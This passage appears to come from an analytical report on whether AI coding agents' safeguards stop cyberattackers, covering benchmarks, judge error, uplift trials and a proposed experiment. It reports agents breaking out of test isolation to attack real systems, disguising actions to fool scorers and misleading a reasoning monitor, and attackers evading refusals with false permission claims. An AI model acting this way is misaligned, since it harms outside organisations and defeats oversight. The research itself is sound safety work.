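Recovering the missing sessions would help less than one might expect. If each of the 80 people in the first version had tried twice and been blocked both times, there would be 170 blocked sessions out of 1,160, or about 15%. That is still far below 80%, because the people who get through produce most of the sessions. Measuring how many attackers the safeguards stop requires counting attackers, and the OALABS study has a sample of only one.

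The Talos collection is probably less skewed than the others because its researchers gathered files that people had exposed by accident, whether or not those people had broken into anything, so it includes some who achieved very little. It also contains much of the most persistent resistance from agents in any of these studies, as we would expect if the other collections are missing the attackers who failed. Talos was still unimpressed by the safeguards.

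Logs from the most careful attackers are also missing, because these attackers may succeed, remove their traces and never appear in a report. If they also know how to avoid refusals, the recovered logs could make the safeguards look better than they are. Nobody knows which of the two missing groups is larger.

The logs show that unrelated attackers, using several different agents, got real help with intrusions by making claims the agents could not check. This took little effort, and refusals often delayed them only briefly. Estimating how often safety training fails overall would also require records of unsuccessful attempts. The developers hold some of these, but Anthropic's study of banned accounts may not include someone who asked for help with an attack, was refused and never tried again.

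## What benchmark success rates measure

Recovered logs come mostly from attackers who got past the safeguards, so they don't show how many others were stopped. In a refusal benchmark, researchers choose a fixed set of malicious requests in advance and record the model's response to every one, so the refusals are counted too. A judge labels each response, and the attack success rate is the share labeled as successful attacks. If 180 of 300 responses get that label, the rate is 60%.

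That figure depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test, so it can differ from an attacker's actual chance of success. Researchers can ask the model for programs or explanations, and they can test it alone, inside an agent, or with its developer's classifiers running. The judge can be a person, another language model or a script that tries to run the code, and the score can count one response per request or the best of several hundred. A model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, so some benchmarks add harmless requests to catch wrongful refusals.

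### Thirteen collections of requests

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of requests, released between July 2023 and October 2025, that researchers use to test whether models will write malicious code. They compared how each team had built its collection and checked its labels, but ran no models themselves. They concluded that refusal rates from different collections can't be meaningfully compared.

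The benchmarks range from 100 entries to 12,662, but a larger one isn't necessarily a better test. The largest, CySecBench, consists of requests that language models generated, filtered and reworded. MCGTest is based on real malicious programs, including those in 21,959 online code repositories. The most common approach is to write a small set of requests by hand and expand it with templates. MalwareBench's 3,520 requests, for example, are 320 handwritten ones in eleven jailbreak versions each. A model that recognises one of the 320 may refuse all eleven versions, so the benchmark is less informative than 3,520 unrelated requests would be.

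Some collections also borrow from others. JailbreakBench reuses requests from AdvBench, one of the earliest. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took two of the three parts of its benchmark, JAWS-Bench, from the earlier RMCBench, and generated the third using requests from the first. If a model does badly on both RMCBench and JAWS-Bench, the second result therefore adds little to the first.

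The mix of requests can change a benchmark score even if the models stay the same. RMCBench contains two kinds of request, and the eleven models in its original test refused 40.36% of one kind and 11.52% of the other. The overall refusal rate was 28.71% because about 60% of the requests were of the first kind. If that share had been 20%, the overall rate would have been about 17%, and at 80% it would have been about 35%.

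Many collections also mix requests for working programs with requests for knowledge. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) sorted prompts from a large pool into 4,748 that ask for code and 1,923 that ask for knowledge. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test, in which thirteen coding models refused requests for harmful information more often than matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models, so a single refusal rate for a mixed collection can hide large differences in how a model responds to the two kinds of request.

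Some requests in jailbreak tests aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten requests that an earlier study, not specific to coding, had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a model answers a harmless request in such a test, the researchers record a successful attack.

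#### Who checks the judge?

None of the thirteen collections reports a standard measure of how closely independent raters agreed on which responses were refusals, but at least three teams compared their judges with people. JailbreakBench includes 300 human-labelled examples, which are used to calibrate its judge. MalwareBench had three experts label 300 responses, and its best judge model agreed with them about 80% of the time. Saha and colleagues checked their judge against their own labels on 100 outputs and found three differences.

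Young and Moody recommend using a panel of judge models from different companies and reporting how closely the models agree. They did this for their collection, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), in which five models decided whether each request asked for code or knowledge. Agreement was 0.775 on requests from CySecBench and 1 on those from MalwareBench, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

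This check is useful, but it can't replace human labels. It is easier to judge whether a request asks for code than whether a response is harmful, and judges can all agree and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found several types of harmful request on which judge models were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss real successes or count failures as successes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of failures that it labels correctly. In the simplest case, which Chouldechova and colleagues work through, the two combine like this:

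observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, an observed success rate of 60% implies a true rate of (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or about 53%. In a test with 300 requests, 160 attacks would have succeeded. The judge would have labeled 152 of them as successes, along with 28 of the 140 failures, for a total of 180.

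The same judge is much more misleading about a safe model. If no attack succeeds, the measured success rate is still 20%. At a true rate of 80%, false positives and false negatives cancel out, and above that the measured rate is too low. Benchmarks of recent models that rarely comply are therefore especially sensitive to false positives.

A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. But the measured success rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more successes on the first and produces more false positives on the second.

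It is hard to say how accurate judge models usually are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four of them on responses to jailbreak attempts, against 6,642 human labels, and found them little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives. But the test was unusually hard, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

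Other judges have done much better. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, reports that its judge agreed with human experts in 97.6% of 250 cases. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found in tests on small models that the reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. A judge's accuracy elsewhere is a poor guide, so researchers need to check it on the models and attacks they are testing.

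Even a perfect judge needs a rule for scoring partial answers. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biology requests, models complied partially 15.8% of the time. The refusal rate was 30.2% when those responses counted as compliance, and 47.3% when they and a few responses that didn't address the request counted as refusals.

#### Does the code run?

Researchers can check part of a coding model's result by running the program it writes. In 2025 Saha and colleagues tested agents built on models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4.1. Their judge scored an average of 58% to 74% of attempts as successful attacks, depending on the setting, but only 4% to 31% produced harmful code that ran.

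That gap may be smaller now. In the setting where only 4% ran, the agents had trouble with basic file editing in about half the runs, and newer agents are probably better at this. But even a program that runs without errors might not work against a real target, which would have its own software and defences. The higher figures measure how often the judge considered the output harmful, and the lower ones how often it also ran in the researchers' test environment, so neither measures how often an intrusion would succeed.

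### One try or twenty?

If a model complies with a malicious request 5% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. For the same model and request, a study that allows one try would therefore report 5%, while a study that counts any success in 20 tries would report about 64%.

Researchers sometimes compare success rates from single attempts directly with success rates from many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, while the older one had one. With 392 independent chances, even a request that works on 1% of tries would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show that the new method was better. Shahriar and colleagues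 found few widely comparable measures for attacks on agents other than the attack success rate, so this kind of problem affects much of the research.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* counts an agent as having attempted a task if at least one of three runs contains no explicit refusal. An agent with an independent 50% chance of refusing each run would have an attempted rate of 87.5%. The rule is a reasonable test of whether an agent reliably refuses, but the attempted rate is not the agent's chance of complying in any one run.

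The success rate over many tries may matter more to a real attacker. The ransomware operator in Gambit's logs got past a refusal by opening a new session and asking again. But real tries usually aren't independent, because a model that firmly refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If a model complies 10% of the time with half the requests in a test and never with the other half, its average rate is 5%. After 20 tries at each request, the attacker will have succeeded with only about 44% of them, compared with 64% if the model had a 5% chance of complying with any request on each try.

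Figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 show how much repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate, though they concern hijacking and aren't evidence about misuse. In one setting without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, success within 200 would have been practically certain. With safeguards, the attack succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. In a separate coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

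Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose the judge with a specificity of 0.80 looks at 20 responses from a model that never complies. If its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly report at least one success about 99% of the time. Its mistakes probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found in practice that a single response flagged as harmful was weak evidence of compliance for attacks that rely on many tries. The study recommends counting a request as a success only after several responses to it have been flagged.

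### Do jailbroken models give worse answers?

A model that an attacker has pushed into complying may give a worse answer than it normally would. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, was early work on this problem, and *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured it using questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse ordinary maths or biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were still right. Some jailbreaks did almost no damage, but others made the model up to 91% less accurate. How often a jailbreak worked didn't predict how much damage it did, and more capable models did no better.

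That last result doesn't seem to hold for recent models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 2%. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not rely on this loss of performance when arguing that a model is safe.

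These were multiple-choice tests, mostly about biology, and an agent has to do much more than choose an answer. When Zhu and colleagues tried nine of the jailbreaks on longer biology tasks in which an agent used tools, the average loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice tests. One plausible explanation is that a complicated jailbreak takes up some of the model's attention, and small errors build up over many steps. But the researchers call the 40% figure preliminary. They had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a determined attacker might find a version that causes a smaller loss.

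Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that the loss of ability can be small for coding agents too. The universal jailbreaks that OpenAI and AISI found for GPT-5.6 seemed to reduce the model's ability only slightly. Many of the attackers in the recovered logs just falsely claimed to have permission, and there is little reason to expect a model that believes such a claim to do worse work than it would for an honest tester.

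### Which errors raise the rate, and which lower it?

Counting false positives, harmless requests and programs that don't work as successes makes reported attack success rates too high, while missing real successes makes them too low. Whether repeated tries exaggerate the danger depends on how many tries a real attacker would get before the developer noticed.

Testing a model without its other safeguards also overestimates the success rate for the finished product. A benchmark of Fable 5.1 alone, for example, could record successes with dual-use requests that Anthropic's other safeguards are designed to block. Testing the whole product avoids this but makes it harder to tell whether the model's safety training or another safeguard stopped a request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100%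 for Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity questions. Since Fable 5's classifiers pass such requests to Opus 4.8, this is weak evidence about Fable 5's own safety training. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

Chat tests can understate the success rate. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 as an agent working through a graphical interface, it found kinds of misuse that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Young and Moody class only two of their thirteen collections, RedCode and JAWS-Bench, as tests of coding agents. Most of the others test a single reply to a single message, so they can miss a model that refuses at first but complies later in the task.

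Anthropic now runs its own tests of malicious use in Claude Code, and newer models refuse more of the malicious requests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 does this much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, although it also refuses more legitimate requests. According to a web summary titled *Claude Code*, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that the model refused 96.72% of malicious requests, compared with 80.94% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview completed 92.75% of the dual-use and harmless tasks, compared with 97.47% for Sonnet 4.6. The two models had slightly different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact.

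An 80.94% refusal rate means that 19.06% of malicious requests got through. If each try independently had that chance of success, an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

Developers can also train their models on fixed public collections, which weakens them as tests. Training on requests like those in MOCHA, another of the thirteen, raised a model's refusal rate by up to 36%. Some of that improvement carried over to other benchmarks, where refusals rose by up to 32.4%. But a high score on a familiar collection may overstate how well a model handles requests it hasn't seen.

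Unlike a test with a fixed list of requests, an attacker can reword a request, divide up the work or lie about its purpose until the model complies. That helps explain how Opus 4.5 could refuse every malicious coding request in Anthropic's test and still help the OALABS attacker break into 14 companies.

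## How much an attacker gains from a compliant agent

Claude did nearly all the hacking in the OALABS case, but the logs don't show how many of the 14 companies the attacker could have breached without it. The uplift from Claude's compliance is the number of breaches the attacker couldn't have managed otherwise, which would be four if ordinary tools were enough to get into ten of the companies, and 14 if they weren't enough for any.

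An attacker can also gain without becoming more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) considers four effects of AI: on the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely each attack is to work and how much harm follows. In the simplest case these multiply:

total harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 50 attackers each try ten targets and succeed one time in ten, for 50 break-ins. If agents let each attacker try 40 targets at the same success rate, the total rises to 200. A study that measured only the success rate would find no uplift. The researchers built nine detailed models of this kind, but the numbers in them are estimates that experts, and language models simulating experts, made from benchmark scores.

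### What the banned accounts show

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers far more attackers than any set of recovered logs. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger set of bans because the records were detailed enough to match the attackers' actions to MITRE's catalogue of techniques. About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code.

Most of the 832 wanted help preparing attacks, such as writing malware and making it harder to detect. Only 54, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The agent-run intrusions in Anthropic's threat reports are therefore unusual even among the misuse that Anthropic catches and can describe in detail.

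Each account got a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The 54 accounts used to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The score adds its parts together, whereas a traditional risk formula multiplies them. Suppose, for simplicity, that each part counts for a third. An attacker with clear intent who gets Claude to write effective malware, but never uses it, would score 67 by addition and zero by multiplication. Addition makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, since it would want to catch this person early. But a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict success.

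The score also doesn't measure uplift, because Anthropic judged the model's contribution from its own records of each account and didn't compare the attackers to similar people without access to Claude. In those records, an attacker who asks for a program he could have downloaded may look much like one who couldn't have obtained it any other way.

#### Did attackers become more dangerous?

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to the others. That would be a large improvement in six months, though Anthropic was adding detection systems for this kind of activity at the time.

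Attackers' requests changed much less than their scores did. The median attacker used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Searching for accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common, while developing malicious tools became 12% less common. These changes suggest more work inside victims' networks. But if many accounts were close to the line between low and medium risk, a small rise in scores would have moved many of them into medium. Some of the increase is probably real, but we can't tell from the study how much.

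#### The weak link with skill

Guru and colleagues also tested whether skilled attackers were the riskiest. Technical skill is part of the score, so they removed it and measured its correlation with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the other components. They conclude that the attackers who get the most from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled.

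This fits the idea that agents make up for a lack of skill, but errors in estimating skill could also have weakened the correlation. Anthropic had to infer each attacker's skill from the account's activity, and someone who lets an agent do everything shows little of what he could do himself. There is also no comparable figure for attackers without AI, so we don't know whether the correlation was stronger before AI.

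Talos, by contrast, found that how much attackers could gain from AI depended largely on their existing skill. The two findings are compatible because Talos examined what people managed to build, while Anthropic's score measures how worrying their activity was.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can provide the missing comparison, because assigning people by chance to work with or without AI should make the two groups similar in other respects. AISI commissioned one from RAND, a research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which they used as chatbots.

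The trial included three end-to-end attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

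These results are weak evidence either for or against uplift. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 people, and a difference of 18 points would be seven of them. With groups that small, the margin of error can be as large as 22 points. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains with or without AI, so those chains could hardly show a difference. The speed figures include only people who finished, so they would understate how much time AI saved if it helped some slower people finish.

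AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Such help could increase the number of attackers even if few complete a difficult attack.

Refusals reduced the gain somewhat. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore compared having an AI that sometimes refused with having no AI at all, whereas a real attacker would probably have another AI model to use instead.

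#### From chatbots to agents

The trial's biggest limitation now is that it tested chatbots rather than agents. In April 2026 the same team gave its challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

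If these results carry over to real novices, the uplift on the harder chains rose from roughly nothing to nearly 100 percentage points in about eight months. This is uncertain because the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not repeat the randomised trial. In one case, a model also used progress another model had left on the target, which saved time and money. But it is hard to believe that people who could install Claude Code would do no better with it than the trial's participants did with chatbots.

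It is less clear what this means for real targets, because the challenges had no defenders trying to detect attackers and shut them out. Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled people may already be able to break into many systems that have known, unpatched flaws, but they note that AI may be helping defenders.

Security competitions provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. About 73% of the 120 active teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 active human-only teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent may have been more skilled or committed than average, which could explain part of the 27-point gap.

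Reports of the same contest differ on which teams benefited most. According to Help Net Security, the AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less-skilled ones. A team's final rank is a poor measure of its initial skill because the AI's help also affects the rank, so the contest can't show whether agents help novices or experts more.

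*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people using AI in a live contest and gave the same challenges to four autonomous agents. The agents beat most of the human teams and would have come second overall. The researchers attribute this to the agents' ability to direct their own prompts and tools. That may also help explain why RAND's participants got so little from chatbots that depended on them for every instruction.

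### Models that rarely refuse

If Claude refuses to help an attacker, he can try an open-weight model instead. Getting past Claude's safeguards therefore gains him only whatever extra help Claude provides over that model, which could be small even if AI in general helps him enormously.

Open-weight models refuse some requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which was made by the Chinese company Z.ai and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It refused most of 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits as an agent. A joint assessment by two government institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found much the same with the Chinese model Kimi K3. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

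People also publish altered versions of open-weight models, which they call "abliterated", that are supposed to refuse less. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) tested whether these versions do better at security work by comparing ordinary and abliterated versions of a DeepSeek model and a GLM model on the same tasks. Some tasks came from CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, and the rest came from CyberGym, where the agent has to write an input that triggers a known flaw.

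| Model | Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by ordinary version | Solved by altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM | CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM | CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it would not have been if one of the 20 tasks that only the altered GLM solved had ended the same way for both models. In a separate set of results on the same 120 tasks, from versions run by outside providers, the ordinary GLM solved 69 and the altered one 56. Those runs also used different software and grading, and nobody could confirm exactly which models the providers had used.

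Refusals don't seem to explain the altered versions' successes. Across seven comparisons, including some extra ones with different settings, the altered version solved a task that the ordinary one failed in 41 cases. The researchers found no refusal by the ordinary version in any of them. In 40, it either reached its step limit or had no recorded finish. However, the researchers used an AI model to check for refusals, and the excerpts it read left out the text of about four-fifths of the messages, so it could have missed some.

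Zabihi and Pelaseyed also ran each task only once per version and didn't confirm that the altered versions refused less. Those versions may have differed from the originals in other ways too. The results still suggest that refusals weren't the main obstacle for these two models, which fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 didn't refuse agentic tasks.

An attacker can still gain a great deal by getting past the safeguards of a leading closed model if those safeguards are strict. OpenAI's Astra, for example, rarely completes exploit-writing tasks unless the user has trusted access.

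### How far behind are the alternatives?

The case for substitution depends on how well the freely available models perform. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that they lagged the frontier by four to seven months. It put the lag at six to ten months through most of 2025, and in November the research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

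AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newest result, compared the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, but only to approved partners. Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well on these tests, and anyone has been able to download it since November. Restricting access to Mythos 5 therefore kept that level of ability from attackers for about five months.

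A model a few months behind the leaders can still be much less capable. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, the leading models reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never reached it. The institutes had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what an attacker could gain by getting past those safeguards.

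The leading models have also become more capable. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Unlike the easier ranges, it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, again with their cyber safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

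How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model therefore depends on the target. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated company network as Opus 4.5, the model the OALABS attacker used. An attacker after similar victims today would probably lose little by downloading a model. Talos's Spanish-speaking attacker did switch after repeated refusals, and still stole a database. An attacker would lose much more against a well-defended network, because the closed models can do things no open-weight model can yet do.

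Cost isn't much of an obstacle to switching to a model like GLM-5.2. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. But running such a model privately takes expensive hardware. Zabihi and Pelaseyed used four to eight data-centre chips for each of their models. An attacker can rent access from a hosting company instead, but the host may then be able to monitor the attacker.

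AISI says the gap matters partly because it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. But publishing a fix can help attackers if users don't get it quickly. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the updates reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

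## Controlled tests that would decide between the views

The three views differ mainly on how much coding agents help attackers and how much the safeguards prevent, and a controlled test could measure both.

The predictions in the table are inferences from each side's arguments. "Large" means a difference of at least 15 percentage points in the share of attacks that succeed. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but researchers need to choose one before they see the results.

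| Comparison | Attackers already get real help | Reported success is overstated | Layered safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with classifiers and monitoring, compared with the same agent without them | Small drop | No clear prediction | Large drop |
| Novices with a safeguarded agent, compared with novices without AI | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Novices with an unrestricted agent, compared with novices without AI | Large gain | Small gain | Large gain |

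The comparisons with novices separate all three views. If novices gain a lot from both the safeguarded and the unrestricted agent, the safeguards are failing. If they gain little from either, the sceptics are right and there is little for safeguards to prevent. If they gain a lot only from the unrestricted agent, that would favour the developers.

The sceptics' doubts were mostly about the agents of 2025. A trial with current models would test whether those doubts still apply, but it wouldn't test whether they were reasonable at the time. The narrower claim that some attackers have used agents to break in doesn't need a trial, because the recovered logs already show it.

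### One model, three versions

The central experiment would give the same tasks to three versions of one model, in the same scaffold:

- The full product has every safeguard that an ordinary customer meets.
- The bare model keeps its safety training but runs without classifiers, account checks or monitoring.
- The unrestricted model doesn't refuse anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls such models "helpful-only" and mentions that the company sometimes uses them in testing.

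Suppose attacks succeed 75% of the time with the unrestricted model, 60% with the bare model and 10% with the full product. Safety training would then account for 15 percentage points of the reduction and the outer layers for 50. OpenAI's test of its own jailbreak, with blocking switched on and then off, measured only the effect of the outer layers. Outsiders can't run the whole experiment on a closed model unless the developer supplies the bare and unrestricted models.

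Removing a model's refusals might also make it better or worse at technical work. To check this, researchers would give all three versions ordinary programming tasks that no safeguard should block. If the unrestricted model does worse on those, its results on the attacks will make safety training look less effective than it is.

Each attack task would come in two forms, with identical work and networks. The user would have permission in one form and falsely claim to have it in the other. For some pairs, the files that the agent reads would contain evidence of who owns the system. For others, nothing in the task would distinguish the honest user from the liar, so any protection would have to come from identity checks or monitoring. The authorised tasks would also measure how much the safeguards hinder defenders. If a product blocks both forms at the same rate, it stops attackers only by refusing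 authorised users just as often.

Researchers would fix the effort for each trial in advance, including the hours, the cost and the number of new sessions. They should allow new sessions because real attackers use them to get past refusals. Each trial would cover the whole attempt, so a success in the fifth session would count as one successful trial.

Monitoring is harder to test because it can take days to work, and staff who know about a test may react differently. Reviewers should therefore be unable to tell the test accounts from ordinary customers' accounts. If they ban an account, the trial should either end or continue from a new account at a cost the researchers set beforehand.

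### Why the network has to be isolated

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been told to exploit a flaw that couldn't be exploited. They attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

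OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents in July and a fourth in August. An outside partner had built all four tests. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. AISI, by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that used this access to target real people and organisations.

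| Tester | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Broke into one company, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |
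| Anthropic | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; AISI found no resulting harm |

Anthropic's models had their safety training but not the usual classifiers or monitoring, so they were close to the bare model in the proposed experiment. AISI had also switched the classifiers off. The experiment's most informative versions are therefore also the most dangerous to run. If agents misbehaved as often as they did in AISI's runs, an agent would act against outsiders in about 74 of 900 trials with an open connection, though the real number would depend on the model and the tasks.

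Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed. It paused its cyber tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation and built a classifier that watches for attempts to leave the test. If the classifier detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

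- Tests have no internet access by default, and testers check the isolation before each one.
- The instructions state which systems and actions are off limits.
- Testers confirm that every task has a solution.
- A monitor follows the agent in real time and can end the exercise.

AISI adopted similar measures and now requires a justification for any internet access.

Confirming that tasks are solvable would also make the experiment more accurate, since an agent will fail an impossible task regardless of its safeguards. The containment monitor could distort the results by ending runs that the product's own safeguards had allowed. Researchers need to record those runs separately, or the product will look safer than it is.

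### Grading outcomes instead of text

The graders should judge what happened on the network, because an agent's account of its work may be wrong or even designed to mislead. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of their actions, all on a small scale. They did so to fool the automatic scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read the transcripts.

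A model's reasoning can also mislead a grader. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught its incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

Graders could instead use records kept on machines the agent can't reach to check whether it gained control of a system or copied a protected file. They shouldn't know which version of the model produced each result, and they shouldn't see the conversation, because refusal messages would reveal the version.

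In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) graded a trial of human penetration testers partly in this way. They accepted a reported finding only if records of the tester's actions supported it. Two experts independently rated the severity of the 128 distinct findings, from 1 point for harmless information to 8 for complete control of a machine, and a third reviewed their disagreements. A scale like this is useful because it can capture partial progress, such as an agent getting halfway through a network, that a pass-or-fail grade would miss.

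### How many trials?

Suppose the unrestricted model really succeeds 75% of the time and the bare model 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the 5% level). The number of trials needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

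Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.75 and 0.60, this gives 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 trials per group. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. Telling 75% from 67.5% takes about 570 per group.

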